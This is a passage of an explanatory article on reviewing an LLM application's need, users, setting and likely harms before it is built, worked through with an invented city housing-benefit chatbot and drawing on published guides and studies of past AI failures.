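# Ethical, safety and fairness review before building an LLM application

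## What is reviewed before anything is built

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program trained on very large collections of writing to generate text in response to text. An LLM application is a product or service built on such a model for a particular purpose, such as taking notes for a doctor or answering questions on a city's website. Before building one, a team has to decide what need it should serve, for whom and in what setting, and whether to use a language model at all. This stage is called problem definition. An up-front review is an examination of ethical, safety and fairness questions during this stage.

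Early review is attractive because a plan is easy to change, but there is nothing to test yet. Reviewers work from a description of the application, some knowledge of its future users and whatever they have learned from similar systems. Governments and companies increasingly expect reviews based on this material, and some laws require them. Whether the material is enough to catch the harms that later occur is an empirical question, and the answer depends a good deal on what counts as catching a harm.

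### The application and the model beneath it

In everyday talk, "AI" can mean either a model or the product built around it. For *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, found that the boundary between models and systems was poorly defined, and proposed a clearer one. They define a model as its trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the architecture that determines how a computer uses them. A system consists of one or more models, an interface that takes in inputs and delivers outputs, and the configuration that connects the parts.

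Most of what an application team decides falls on the system side of that line. The team writes the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives along with the user's words. It may attach a database from which software retrieves passages relevant to each question. It may also add filters that block certain inputs or outputs, though the line is less clear for these because a filter can contain trained parameters of its own. The EU's AI Act makes a similar distinction. Under *Recital 97*, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. An LLM application, as the term is used here, also includes the human procedures around the software, such as rules for who answers when the chatbot cannot.

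A model can be harmless in one application and harmful in another. Sun and colleagues cite the Chinese application AlienChat. A court convicted its developers of producing obscene material and blamed them rather than the underlying model, because it found that the system-level components had elicited the output. A safety report from the model's maker would have been a poor guide to that application's safety.

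Before launch, reviewers also cannot read every answer an LLM application might compose, as they could with an older chatbot that picks its replies from a fixed list. Auckland Council's *Council AI tool saves Aucklanders up to nine minutes per request* (2026), a press release, describes an assistant through which residents report problems such as graffiti and missed bin collections. It recognises details in photographs, asks follow-up questions and composes each response.

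### An invented example: the housing-benefit chatbot

In this invented example, a city has planned but not yet built a chatbot to answer residents' questions about housing benefit, a payment that helps people on low incomes with their rent. The city expects 20,000 questions a month. It would buy access to a model from an AI company, write the instructions, connect the model to the city's benefit rules and put the chat window on its website. The chatbot would explain the rules, and council officers would still decide claims.

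The invented chatbot's volume is plausible for a large city. Auckland's assistant passed 10,000 sessions in about its first two months, and one session can hold several questions. At 20,000 answers a month, even a 1% error rate would give residents 200 wrong answers.

### Who is involved, and who is merely affected

A provider is the organisation that supplies an AI system, and a deployer is the one that puts it to use. In the European Commission's online text of *Article 3* of the AI Act, "provider" also covers a public authority that has a system developed for it and puts it into service under its own name. The invented city would therefore be both the provider and the deployer of the chatbot, even if a contractor wrote all the code. The AI company would remain the provider of the model.

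This division of labour leaves gaps in what each party knows. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) identifies two of them in its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), which it is now revising. Developers often lack information about how others will use their system, and deployers may not recognise that their use carries risks the developer did not anticipate. A model company cannot be expected to know the city's appeal deadlines, and the city may have little idea how the model behaves when a question mixes two languages.

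Users are the people who interact with the application directly. Affected persons are all those the application can benefit or harm, whether or not they use it. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, describe an LLM that helps physicians take clinical notes. The physician is the user, but an error in the notes can hurt the patient and may also affect families, insurers and hospital administrators. They concede that listing every affected person can seem intractable and that there is no formula for deciding whom to put first. They suggest looking for people who are poorly represented in the design process and people whom the system is most likely to harm. For the housing-benefit chatbot, these would include children in a household that falls behind on its rent, and might include the call-centre staff who have to deal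 with a wrong answer.

Reviewers also need to know how people will use the application. The intended use is the one the team designs for. Foreseeable misuse is any other use the team could reasonably expect, with or without bad intent. For example, a housing officer could predict that a resident would paste an eviction notice into a chatbot designed only for questions about housing benefit and ask what to do. The risk then depends largely on the interaction context, which includes who is using the application, what they know and need, the interface, the pressure they are under and the help available. A vague answer that would be a nuisance to someone sitting beside an adviser is dangerous for someone alone with a phone the night before a deadline.

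### Where the review falls in the life of a project

*Large Language Models in the Data Science Lifecycle* (2025) notes that there is no single agreed way to divide a project into stages, but finds that the various schemes converge. It adopts a five-stage version: problem definition, data collection, data exploration, model building and evaluation, and deployment and maintenance. A team that buys access to a finished model skips much of the work in the middle stages. It makes most of its own decisions at the start, when it chooses the purpose and the users, and again when it configures and launches the product.

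British government teams have a formal version of this opening stage, called discovery, which typically lasts four to eight weeks. The guide *How the discovery phase works* tells them not to start building during this time. A team that arrives with a solution must first restate it as a problem. For example, "We need an interactive map of our contact centres" becomes a question about how people can find the nearest one. The guide also says that stopping at the end of discovery is not a failure if the research supports that decision.

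NIST likewise expects early work to lead to a decision. In the MAP function of its framework, an organisation establishes a system's purpose, setting, users and likely impacts. NIST says the organisation should then know enough to make an initial "go/no-go decision" on whether to design, develop or deploy the system. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), a framework for outside assessors, treats the value proposition and problem formulation as a separate stage to assess. Assessors ask, among other things, whether evidence supports the formulation and whether the team has documented how it arrived at it. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (Smith, Deng and colleagues, 2025) also puts problem formulation first, when "very little or no technical work" exists.

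Up-front review takes place before there is anything to run. Testing before launch needs a working prototype, and monitoring after launch deals with real users. In the invented city, an up-front reviewer might ask whether people who write limited English would get worse answers. A tester could give a prototype the same few hundred questions in fluent and in halting English and compare the error rates. After launch, officials could look for the problem in complaints and in benefit claims that went wrong.

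None of these activities replaces the others. NIST cautions that risks measured in a laboratory or controlled environment may differ from those that emerge in operation. This caution applies even more to a review done before anything is built, because such a review is further from real use than a laboratory test. The advantage of reviewing this early is that the team can still choose a different purpose or decide not to build an application at all.

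### Five kinds of harm

*Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022) provides a common vocabulary for harm by sorting the harms found in a review of computing research into five kinds. Smith and colleagues later adapted the scheme to generative AI.

Representational harm occurs when a system reproduces demeaning or limiting beliefs about a social group. A language model does this when it writes "woman doctor" as though doctors were normally men.

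Allocative harm occurs when a system withholds information, opportunities or resources from disadvantaged groups, in areas such as housing, employment or healthcare. For example, New York City's chatbot for business owners suggested that landlords could discriminate against tenants who pay with Section 8 vouchers, a federal rent subsidy, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). A landlord who followed that answer, rather than the chatbot itself, would have withheld the housing, and the person turned away might never have heard of the chatbot.

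A quality-of-service harm arises when a system works worse for some groups of people than for others. The 2022 review cites research that found speech recognition had word error rates of 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. Similarly, an LLM chatbot might handle a question in standard English but misread the same question in dialect. The review also counts extra effort as harm, so a resident who has to rephrase a question three times has been harmed even if the fourth answer is right.

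Interpersonal harm is damage to relations between people or to a person's control over their own life, well-being or privacy. For example, an LLM may reveal someone's private information, which another user then exploits without that person's permission. Societal harm is indirect and cumulative. If LLMs make disinformation cheaper to produce, the damage to public knowledge may be serious even though no single output caused it.

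The five kinds of harm overlap heavily. The 2022 review found more than one type in about 80% of the articles it coded. In the invented city, a chatbot that misreads questions from people who are still learning English causes a quality-of-service harm, which becomes an allocative harm if they then miss a payment. The scheme is limited as a checklist because it draws on academic literature with a largely Eurocentric outlook, and the review itself warns that a taxonomy can hinder practitioners' imagination and divert attention from other harms. For the housing-benefit chatbot, reviewers also have to ask about plain error, because allocative and quality-of-service harms are both about unequal treatment, and a wrong deadline that costs every resident money alike fits neither well.

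### Foreseen, acted on, prevented

Saying that a review "caught" a harm can mean three things. The table shows the difference, using as an example the risk that the invented chatbot gives residents the wrong deadline for appealing against a benefit decision.

| Claim | Meaning | In the invented city | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreseen | Reviewers named the harm specifically enough for the team to do something about it | The review lists wrong appeal deadlines as a risk | The written review |
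| Acted on | The team changed the design, restricted the use or decided not to build | Questions about deadlines now lead to a fixed text that an officer has checked | The review and a record of the resulting decision |
| Prevented | The harm is absent, or rarer, in actual use because of what the review changed | Fewer residents miss the deadline than would have done without the fixed text | Data from real use, with something to compare them to |

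"The chatbot may be inaccurate" does not count as foresight, because it is true of every LLM application and gives the team nothing to act on.

Reviewers can identify a risk without the product changing, sometimes for defensible reasons. NIST observes that no organisation can eliminate every failure and that trying to can waste scarce resources. NIST also says an organisation can mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept a high-priority risk. Accepting a risk means recording it and leaving the product unchanged. Transferring it, say through a contract that makes a supplier pay for errors, may not change what residents read. A long list of well-described risks is therefore much better evidence of a careful review than of a safe design.

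Measures taken to reduce a risk can also fail. After journalists exposed the New York chatbot's errors in 2024, the city added disclaimers, improved some answers and appeared to narrow the range of questions the chatbot would take. The Markup reports that the chatbot still failed to answer readers' questions properly. In January 2026 a new mayor called it "functionally unusable", and by 4 February the city had taken it down. The city made these repairs after launch, and The Markup's account does not cover what officials foresaw beforehand. But there is no reason to expect a disclaimer to work better because a team chose it during problem definition. NIST calls the risk that remains after such measures residual risk, and it falls on users and other affected people.

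Prevention is the hardest of the three to establish because it requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. If the invented city launches its chatbot and receives no complaints about deadlines, the fixed text may have worked. But few residents may have asked about deadlines, or those who missed one may never have learned why. Comparing similar residents with and without the fixed text would be far more informative. Deciding not to build is the extreme case. It rules out every harm from the application, but with no use to observe, there is no way to know how much harm there would have been. It also leaves the original need unmet.

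Losses at each step compound. In an invented example, ten harms would occur if nobody reviewed the plan. Reviewers foresee eight, the team acts on four of those, and two of the four changes work. The review foresaw 80% of the harms but prevented only 20%. It would look excellent in an experiment that measured only foresight and poor in a count of later harms.

An incident is a recorded event in which an AI system directly or indirectly led to harm. Reviewers may have missed the danger, they may have identified it and been overruled, or the team may have tried a remedy that failed. To tell which happened, an investigator needs the impact assessment, which is the structured written record of the system's purpose, the people it affects, its possible harms and the planned safeguards. The investigator also needs to know which of those safeguards the team built.

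## Questions about the need, the users and the setting

Several companies and research groups have published guides on what a team should write down during an up-front review. They wrote for different readers, which explains most of the gaps in their guides.

Smith and colleagues spent 16 months compiling *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook*. They reviewed more than 100 articles and other resources, held a brainstorming session with 18 AI ethics experts from industry and academia, and collected comments from eight experts, five of whom had attended the session. Because the playbook draws on published research and expert opinion, it is probably a better guide to known problems than to new ones. It is based on value pluralism, the view that people with different values can reach different but equally valid conclusions, so it provides questions and checklists to help teams make their own decisions.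 It is mainly for people who research and build models, so some items in the first stage, such as the licence for a released dataset, matter little to a city that rents a model.

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Guide* (2022) accompanies a form that the company requires its own teams to complete. It came out five months before ChatGPT, and its running example is a system that predicts how long patients will stay in hospital. Callaghan Innovation's *Microsoft Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template* is a later copy of the form, which the New Zealand government agency completed for GovGPT, a chatbot that runs on an OpenAI model. Google PAIR's *People + AI Guidebook* (2019) is design advice from a research team at Google. Google has since updated it and recommended it for generative AI products in *People-centered AI*. The Vector Institute's *Principles in Action Playbook* is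 a six-page worksheet from a Canadian research institute. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* is advice to developers from a company that makes models.

All five groups tell teams to compare the proposed system with other ways of doing the job and to plan for people to help oversee it. Their advice differs more in what it leaves out than in what it includes.

| Guide | Detailed on | Little or nothing on |
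|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues, first stage | Past failures, harm from a system that works, consulting people early | The user's situation at the moment of use |
| Microsoft, impact assessment guide | Kinds of use, affected persons, evidence that the system suits its purpose | Long conversations, systems that take actions |
| Google PAIR, chapter on user needs | Evidence of need, automating or assisting | Deliberate misuse |
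| Vector Institute | Reasons to avoid AI, helping users recover from errors | Past failures, deliberate misuse |
| OpenAI | Permissions, risky actions, handing over to a person | Affected persons who are not users |

### The need, and the simplest thing that would meet it

Google PAIR and the Vector Institute both want teams to ask first how they might meet a particular human need, and then whether AI has anything distinctive to offer, rather than starting with whether they can use AI for something. In Google PAIR's worksheet, *User Needs + Defining Success*, the team lists each piece of evidence with its date and source, states the need, and completes a sentence explaining why AI can or cannot help. Microsoft asks how people do the task today and what evidence will show that the system beats other solutions. That evidence can come from expert interviews, surveys, experiments or watching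 people work.

How a team words the need can change what it builds. Microsoft's *LLMs Project Guide* tells teams to define the problem "in business terms" and, where possible, to choose measures that relate to business performance. A city following this advice might write "reduce calls about housing benefit by 30%", and a chatbot could meet that target by frustrating residents until they gave up. Smith and colleagues suggest listing the nuance lost when a team turns its goal into a task for a model. The city's goal may be that residents receive the benefit they qualify for, while the model's task is to answer questions correctly. A resident who never thinks to ask about an extra payment would miss out on it even if every answer were right.

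Whether the need calls for a language model is a separate question. Google PAIR's *User Needs* chapter observes that a rule-based solution often works as well as AI or better, and is easier to build, explain and maintain. The Vector Institute advises against AI under several conditions, including when predictability is essential or when errors would do more harm than a small rise in the success rate would do good. OpenAI, which has a commercial reason to encourage building, gives similar advice about agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. It recommends them for work that involves nuanced judgement, unwieldy rules or a lot of free text. Otherwise, it advises, a deterministic solution (software that follows fixed rules) may be enough.

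The housing-benefit case matches entries both for and against using a language model, so these lists do not settle it. Residents describe their circumstances in their own words, which favours a model, but a wrong answer can cost someone their rent money. Dividing the job between the model and other software is more productive than scoring the case against the lists. Microsoft's project guide describes a design for cases where showing users generated text is risky, in which the model identifies what the user needs and the software replies with a template. The city could use a model to recognise a question about appeals and then display a paragraph that an officer wrote.

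Guides to these questions do not always reach the people who could act on the answers. In *Investigating How Practitioners Use Human-AI Guidelines*, Yildirim, Pushkarna and colleagues (2023) interviewed 31 designers, product managers and user researchers at 14 organisations who had used Google's guidebook. Five said it had helped them judge whether AI suited a problem. But a major complaint was that the edition available then helped people solve a problem they already had and gave little help in choosing the right one. One designer said that many projects arrived "pre-baked with machine learning", so the designer could seldom ask whether to use it. Another recalled testing a feature that no one really wanted, and regretted not having objected earlier.

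The interviews cannot establish how common this is, because 16 of the 31 interviewees worked at Google, where the study originated, and none was an engineer or data scientist. But the interviews point to a problem that better wording would not fix. Smith and colleagues' checklist first has the team name someone responsible for using the playbook, but that person also needs the authority to answer "no".

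### Assisting a person or replacing one

Google PAIR recommends automating tasks that people find tedious or lack the knowledge to do, and assisting people where they enjoy the task, bear responsibility for the result or face high stakes. The Vector Institute distinguishes three levels of automation: the user keeps complete control, the system suggests what to do, or the system decides on the user's behalf.

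Housing benefit again fits both halves of Google's advice, because residents lack the knowledge to interpret the rules and the stakes are high. Google's usual safeguard for automation is to let users preview, edit or undo the result, but this works only if they can recognise a mistake. A housing officer can check a draft answer against the rules, but a resident who asked because they didn't know the rules cannot easily do so.

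The invented city could therefore have the model draft replies for call-centre staff, who would check them before residents saw them. If each check took two minutes, 20,000 questions a month would require about 667 hours, the full working time of four or five people. Residents would also have to wait for office hours. Staff who have to clear hundreds of drafts a day may stop reading them closely, and the city would then be paying for checks that no longer protected residents. Drafting for staff is the safer design only if they have time to question the drafts and correct them.

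### Users, uses and everyone else

Microsoft defines an intended use by who is using the system, what they want to achieve and where they are. The team first lists every use it can imagine, "no matter how outlandish", and then sorts them into intended uses, unsupported uses and misuse. In the hospital example, allocating beds is an intended use. An insurer's refusal to pay for days beyond the predicted stay is an unsupported use, meaning one the team can foresee but has not designed or tested for. Hacking the system to change nurses' shifts is misuse. Microsoft also counts honest mistakes as misuse, so foreseeable misuse, as used here, covers both unsupported uses and misuse.

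Teams can list the uses they exclude, as in the "explicitly excluded use cases" field of Microsoft's *RAI Plan Template*, but a resident with an eviction notice will not have read that list. Smith and colleagues concede that awareness of an unintended use does not necessarily reduce its harm, though it can point the team towards a remedy. The team therefore also has to decide, for each excluded use, what the application will do when someone attempts it anyway.

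Organisations sometimes find new uses for a system after it is built. Tradewind AI's *RAI Toolkit*, written for US defence projects, includes a question about risks from using a system for a new purpose or combining it with components that do not exist yet. In the invented city, a later administration might search the chat records for signs of benefit fraud. Residents who expected this would ask fewer questions, including ones that would have kept their claims accurate. If the team foresees such searches in time, it can delete the records after a short period.

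The Vector Institute asks, "Who is not your user?" The question can cover both people who should not rely on the application, such as a tenant with a court hearing tomorrow, and people who will never use it but will be affected by it, such as that tenant's children or landlord. Microsoft provides ten prompts for identifying the second group, ranging from the people who operate a system to bystanders, family members and communities with few digital skills.

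Microsoft's hospital example also shows why a label like "patients" is too broad. The imagined team separates emergency patients from those with scheduled surgery. Staff handling emergencies are under more stress, and the predictions for emergency patients are likely to be less accurate because some have no medical history on file. The team would miss this combination of problems if it averaged results across all patients or divided them only by age or sex.

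Smith and colleagues are more demanding about timing, advising teams to consider talking to the people most likely to be harmed before formulating the task, or to read the relevant research if they lack the resources to consult. The timing affects what people can change. Tenants who see a finished plan for a chatbot can improve its wording, but if the council asks them earlier, they may explain that they mostly call because they can't understand its letters.

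### Past failures and reasons not to build

Smith and colleagues have teams examine whether earlier data collection or technology in the same field was unfair, biased or unsuccessful, and what their own project would do differently. For the invented city, the obvious precedent is New York's chatbot, which disclaimers failed to fix. Promising to add a disclaimer would therefore be a poor answer. It would be better to keep the model from writing answers about evictions, because those answers could do serious damage.

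A system can also do harm even when it works as intended. Smith and colleagues discuss a Stanford project in which researchers trained a model to predict sexual orientation from photographs of faces. They reject the idea that a face reveals sexual orientation, and warn that a label could harm someone whether or not it is correct. Families may throw young people out, and some countries treat homosexuality as a crime. They think the researchers would probably have changed or abandoned the project if they had engaged with social science on gender and sexuality. The housing-benefit chatbot could do milder harm in a similar way. If it works well for most residents, the council may close the telephone line that the others depend on.

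The guides are much less definite about when to stop. Smith and colleagues say they give no rule for deciding which consequences should force a redesign. But when discussing a model that predicted prison terms, they call it best practice not to pursue a task with foreseeable harm, even if the harm is unintended. Taken literally, this would rule out almost every LLM application, including one that explains housing benefit. Microsoft restricts certain uses centrally and sends sensitive ones to a specialist office, which helps with extreme cases but leaves most ordinary ones to the team.

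Teams can write their own conditions for not building. Google PAIR's worksheet has a template for use after launch, in which the team commits to a stated action if a measure crosses a stated threshold. The same form works before a team builds anything. The city might write, "If the council cannot pay for staff to take over urgent conversations, we will not build a chatbot for residents." It should do so before signing a contract or announcing a launch date, while it is still easy to decide against building.

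### The interaction context

Microsoft accepts descriptions of the setting as broad as "at home" or "online". Such broad descriptions leave out most of what determines the risk of a language model that takes almost any question. Google's more recent principles, reproduced in *Principles for AI design by PAIR* (Design Principles FTW, 2025), recognise that people use AI differently in different contexts and may use it for unexpected tasks. A team still has to work out what this means for its own users, mostly by thinking through the situation and talking to people who know it.

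Reviewers can begin by asking what users know. A resident may leave out a fact that decides the answer, such as that an adult son has moved back home. An experienced officer would ask who lives in the household, so the chatbot's instructions should include that question. Residents can also misunderstand the chatbot, and Microsoft recommends considering what a non-expert might assume about a system. Someone might type "I started a new job on Monday" into a chat window on the council's website and believe they have informed the council. Months later the council could demand the overpaid benefit back, even though everything the chatbot said was correct.

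Microsoft has teams record the region along with the language, such as British English, and warns that systems may work poorly for non-native speakers. Its training page *Identify risks* gives the example of a chatbot that tells a pregnant woman to consult the National Health Service, which is useful advice only if she lives in Britain. Housing benefit rules are even more local. An answer based on another city's rules would look just like a correct one to the resident, so the city should supply its own rules and have the chatbot decline to answer when they do not cover the question.

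The guides say little about distress and time pressure, apart from Microsoft's mention of stressed hospital staff. Google PAIR observes that people in a hurry may prefer to give up control, as when a cook uses a rice cooker's automatic setting on a weeknight. This is a designer's judgement, but it suggests a risk that the resident with the least time before a deadline will also be the least likely to check the answer. That resident needs the telephone number and the next step in the first two lines, and a careful explanation of exceptions further down may not help.

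Conversations can also go wrong gradually. A resident might mention two children at the start, ask eight questions, and then receive an answer that ignores the children. Or the chatbot might misread the first message and build on the mistake. Each reply might look reasonable to a reviewer who saw it alone. If the chatbot restated the important facts before answering, the resident could correct them. In other applications, the risk comes from the length of the relationship. Smith and colleagues describe companion chatbots that are designed to keep people talking and can create dependency and heartbreak.

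The interface changes which precautions are possible. A designer told Yildirim and colleagues that when a system is unsure what someone wants, the best practice is to confirm what the person said in voice and to offer several options in chat. The city could not simply connect its web chatbot to a telephone line, because a caller cannot click on a link or reread a list of documents, and may mishear "fifteen days" as "fifty". On the web, a warning at the end of a long answer may be out of sight on a small screen.

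A city can easily promise users access to a person, but providing it is expensive. A button marked "Talk to an adviser" that opens a contact form does not provide it. OpenAI recommends handing over to a person when a system repeatedly fails to understand a user or is about to do something risky. Suppose 5% of the invented city's 20,000 monthly questions need a person and each takes ten minutes. That is about 167 hours a month, or roughly one full-time post. If half of these questions arrive in the evening, the city must either staff the evening or tell people when someone will reply.

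The actions an application can take by itself matter at least as much as the text it can write. OpenAI's *Building agents* distinguishes a chatbot that answers questions from an agent that uses tools to act on the user's behalf. OpenAI's practical guide recommends rating each tool by whether it only reads information or also changes it, whether someone can reverse the action, what account permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. In the invented city, searching the published rules would be low risk. Looking up a resident's claim would change nothing but could expose private information to whoever is holding the phone. Submitting a change of circumstances could alter a payment, and withdrawing a claim could stop one.

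A resident who gets a wrong answer can still ask someone else before acting on it, but when the application takes the action itself, the first sign of a mistake may be a missing payment. OpenAI recommends human oversight of high-risk actions "until confidence in the agent's reliability grows". The team should decide in advance what evidence would justify that confidence, because a few months without reported mistakes may only mean that nobody has noticed them.

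### From "we need a chatbot" to a problem statement

In the invented city, the project begins with a message from a senior manager: "We need a chatbot for housing benefit." The team first borrows a technique from a designer whom Yildirim and colleagues interviewed. The designer had coworkers on a medical project fill in the same worksheet separately, and their differing answers about the user, the use and its value gave them something definite to discuss. In the city, the benefits manager writes that the users are residents, while the call-centre manager writes that they are call-centre staff. Both had supported "the chatbot" for weeks without noticing that they wanted different products.

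The team then reads 400 recent enquiries. Of these, 160 are about the progress of a claim, 120 are about which documents to send, 80 are about how the rules apply to someone's circumstances, and 40 involve an appeal, rent arrears or a threatened eviction. A chatbot that has no access to claims cannot answer the questions about progress. A page that shows the progress of a claim would serve those residents better, and a checklist would deal with most questions about documents. A language model has a clear advantage only for the 20% of enquiries about individual circumstances. The 10% that involve an appeal, arrears or eviction should reach a person.

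The chat window might still receive all 20,000 questions a month, because residents will not sort them before typing. So the team has the model sort every question but write answers only to those about the rules. The resulting problem statement fits on a page.

| Question | The invented city's answer | What it changes in the design |
|---|---|---|
| What is the need? | Residents cannot find out quickly how the rules apply to them or what to do next | The city measures whether residents take the right next step, as well as how many calls it receives |
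| What is the evidence? | The 400 enquiries, plus interviews with tenants and call-centre staff | The city builds a progress page and a document checklist first |
| Why a language model? | Residents describe their circumstances in their own words | The model sorts all questions and writes answers only about the rules |
| Does it assist or replace a person? | It replaces a first conversation about the rules; officers still decide claims | The chatbot never predicts whether a claim will succeed |
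| Who will use it, and where? | Residents with a claim or thinking of making one, often on a phone in the evening | Answers are short, start with the next step and ask for missing facts |
| Who should not rely on it? | Anyone facing eviction or an appeal deadline | These residents see a text that an officer has checked, and a staffed telephone number |
| Who else does it affect? | Children, partners, landlords and call-centre staff | The telephone line stays open, and staff can read a conversation before taking it over |
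| Which uses does the city exclude? | Deciding claims, giving legal advice and recording changes | The chatbot has no access to claims and cannot submit forms |
| What misuse can it foresee? | A resident mentions a new job and believes that this counts as reporting it | The chatbot replies that it has not told the council, and links to the form |
| What failed before? | New York's chatbot gave unlawful advice, and disclaimers did not cure it | A named officer approves the source texts and updates them when the rules change |
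| When will the city not build? | If the new web pages meet most of the need, if nobody can maintain the texts, if it cannot staff the urgent line, or if the accuracy it needs is out of reach | The city tries the web pages before it signs a contract for a model |

Most of the useful answers in the statement are specific enough that they could turn out to be wrong. For example, describing the users as "residents" would have been true but would have changed nothing, while "residents on a phone in the evening" affects the length of an answer and the staffing of the urgent line. The city can check that description against its website records before it spends any money.

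Changing one answer can change the whole application. If the call-centre manager had won the argument, the users would be trained staff, and the tool could quote the rules at length and offer two readings of an ambiguous case. If the council wanted the chatbot to record a new job, the misunderstanding about reporting would largely disappear, but the city would have to confirm who was typing, show the resident the exact change before submitting it, and provide a way to reverse it before the next payment.

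## Comparing the performance needed with the performance to expect

One of the invented city's conditions for not building the chatbot was that it could not be made accurate enough. To apply this condition, the team has to estimate how well the chatbot must perform and how well it probably will, before building it. Saxena, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *AI Mismatches*, base a method on the gap between these two estimates. They argue that some ideas for AI systems are bound to fail from the start, because the task requires better performance than a team can realistically expect from a model.

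Performance here means how well a model does a task that meets a human need, whatever its score on a technical measure. The same speech recogniser could be good enough for voicemail, where a transcript is useful even if several words are wrong, but dangerous in a court, which needs the exact words.

### From 774 cases to seven matrices

Saxena and colleagues collected 478 cases of harm from two incident databases and earlier research, then merged those with similar causes and outcomes, which left 261. They added 64 widely used applications, such as Siri, and 449 industry case studies, for a total of 774. The additions matter because researchers cannot learn what distinguishes failures from successes by studying only failures.

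Five researchers rated each case by the expertise and performance the task required. They then wrote possible causes of failure on sticky notes and grouped them in weekly meetings over 12 months. About 20 academics, five data scientists and three designers gave feedback. The result is a careful interpretation of the cases and does not estimate how likely a particular kind of system is to cause harm.

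The method uses seven matrices, each a three-by-three grid. A team places its idea on each grid and discusses why it belongs there. Red squares mark the highest risk, pink and yellow less, and uncoloured squares mark low risk. The first three matrices in the table are the core ones. The other four help a team that is unsure where to place its idea on those three.

| Matrix | The two axes | In the invented city |
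|---|---|---|
| Required performance | Performance to expect; minimum performance needed | Answers about the rules must almost always be right |
| Disparate performance | Expected gap between groups; importance of avoiding it | A large gap would matter because the benefit pays for housing |
| Cost of errors | Performance to expect; severity of the consequences | A wrong document list wastes a trip, but a wrong deadline can cost a month's rent |
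| Data quality | Quality of the data; the task's tolerance for poor data | Some of the council's pages are out of date |
| Model unobservables | Importance of facts the model cannot see; their effect on its performance | A resident may not mention that an adult son has moved home |
| Expectation of errors | How often users expect errors; tolerance for errors | Residents expect the council's website to be right |
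| Error detection and mitigation | Ease of detecting errors; effort needed to put them right | Residents cannot easily recognise a wrong rule, and reversing its effects may take an appeal |

The data-quality and unobservables matrices help a team judge what performance to expect, and the two matrices about errors help it judge how serious a mistake would be. If an idea falls in a red square, the team can look for ways to improve the system's performance or change the idea so that lower performance is acceptable.

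### Same technology, different stakes

Saxena and colleagues tried the matrices on three pairs of real systems. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania built both systems in the first pair from public administrative records. Its Family Screening Tool estimates how likely a child is to enter foster care within two years, and hotline workers use the score to help decide whether to investigate a report of maltreatment. Hello Baby makes a similar prediction about newborns, but the county uses it to offer families voluntary support.

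A false alarm from the screening tool can contribute to separating a family, while a false alarm from Hello Baby sends parents information they did not need. A family that Hello Baby misses can still use the services open to everyone. Both use patchy, biased records, which are too poor for the screening tool but adequate for Hello Baby because the county changed what happens after the prediction.

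The second pair uses language models. Gizmodo's owner had a bot write and publish entertainment articles without human oversight, which were full of mistakes. Duolingo, a language-learning company, has a model draft material for lessons, and its teaching experts often keep the best three sentences out of ten. In the third pair, Thomson Reuters' CLEAR flags suspicious financial transactions for a professional to review. The company's Fraud Detect used much less reliable data to judge claims for public benefits, and could deny or suspend benefits automatically. Saxena and colleagues link Fraud Detect to about 600,000 people in California losing essential services.

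These comparisons explain the failures well, but the researchers already knew how all six systems had turned out. Their treatment of Gizmodo shows how much the ratings depend on judgement. They first rate the severity of errors in entertainment articles as low, then say the severity rose because nobody was there to catch the errors. It would take an experiment to find out whether a team that didn't know the outcome would choose the same squares.

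The matrices also leave out deliberate misuse and unintended privacy violations. They have no obvious place for harm to people whose work a successful system replaces, although the paper acknowledges that Duolingo laid off 10% of its contractors. Nor do they prescribe a decision, because Saxena and colleagues wanted teams to be free to interpret risk in their own setting. A team under pressure to launch can therefore put its idea in a red square, promise to be careful and launch anyway. The invented city would do better to set a limit on the harm it will accept before it estimates the chatbot's performance.

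### Failures that a better model would not cure

In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) examined 283 cases from 2012 to 2021, before the current generation of chatbots, in which a failure of AI had caused harm. They objected that AI's critics, like its promoters, tended to assume that the technology worked. For example, an ethics review might ask whether a hiring tool was fair without asking whether it could identify good employees.

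Raji and colleagues sorted the failures into four groups. The first is impossible tasks, such as inferring criminality from a face. They include predictive policing in this group because it needs accurate records of when and where crimes occur, and no such records exist. The second is engineering failures. Idaho, for example, set limits on disability assistance with a formula whose developers had to throw out two-thirds of their records because of errors.

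Other systems fail after launch, when people use them in ways the designers did not plan for. Las Vegas police used unsuitable photographs in almost half of their facial-recognition searches in one year. The last group is communication failures, including false advertising. The start-up ScaleFactor sold AI that could supposedly replace accountants, while dozens of accountants did most of the work by hand.

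These cases are too old to show how often today's models fail, but the taxonomy still helps a team work out which problems a better model would solve. No model can take account of a fact the resident leaves out. If the council's page gives last year's limit on savings, even a very capable model may repeat it. A council that advertises "instant benefits advice" will encourage residents to trust the chatbot more than they should. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) reproduced the taxonomy for general-purpose AI and warned that such problems may appear only in real use.

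### Estimating performance that changes within months

Judgements about the model itself can go out of date before a project is finished. Gizmodo's bot had put the *Star Wars* films in the wrong order, and in 2025 Saxena and colleagues wrote that ordering them correctly required a common-sense understanding of time that language models lacked. That claim would be a poor basis for a decision at the end of 2026, because the best current models rarely fail at sorting lists and similar exercises, although they still make some surprising mistakes.

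*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) looked for these mistakes by giving 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Their estimated chance of being right on all of 16 tries at a family, four for each variant, averaged 85.8%.

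The estimated score for each question is the number of ways to draw four correct answers from the six, divided by the number of ways to draw any four. If five of the six answers are correct, 5 of the 15 possible draws contain only correct answers, so the score is one third. The family's score is the product of the scores for its four variants. One wrong answer in 24 can therefore reduce a family's score from 100% to 33%.

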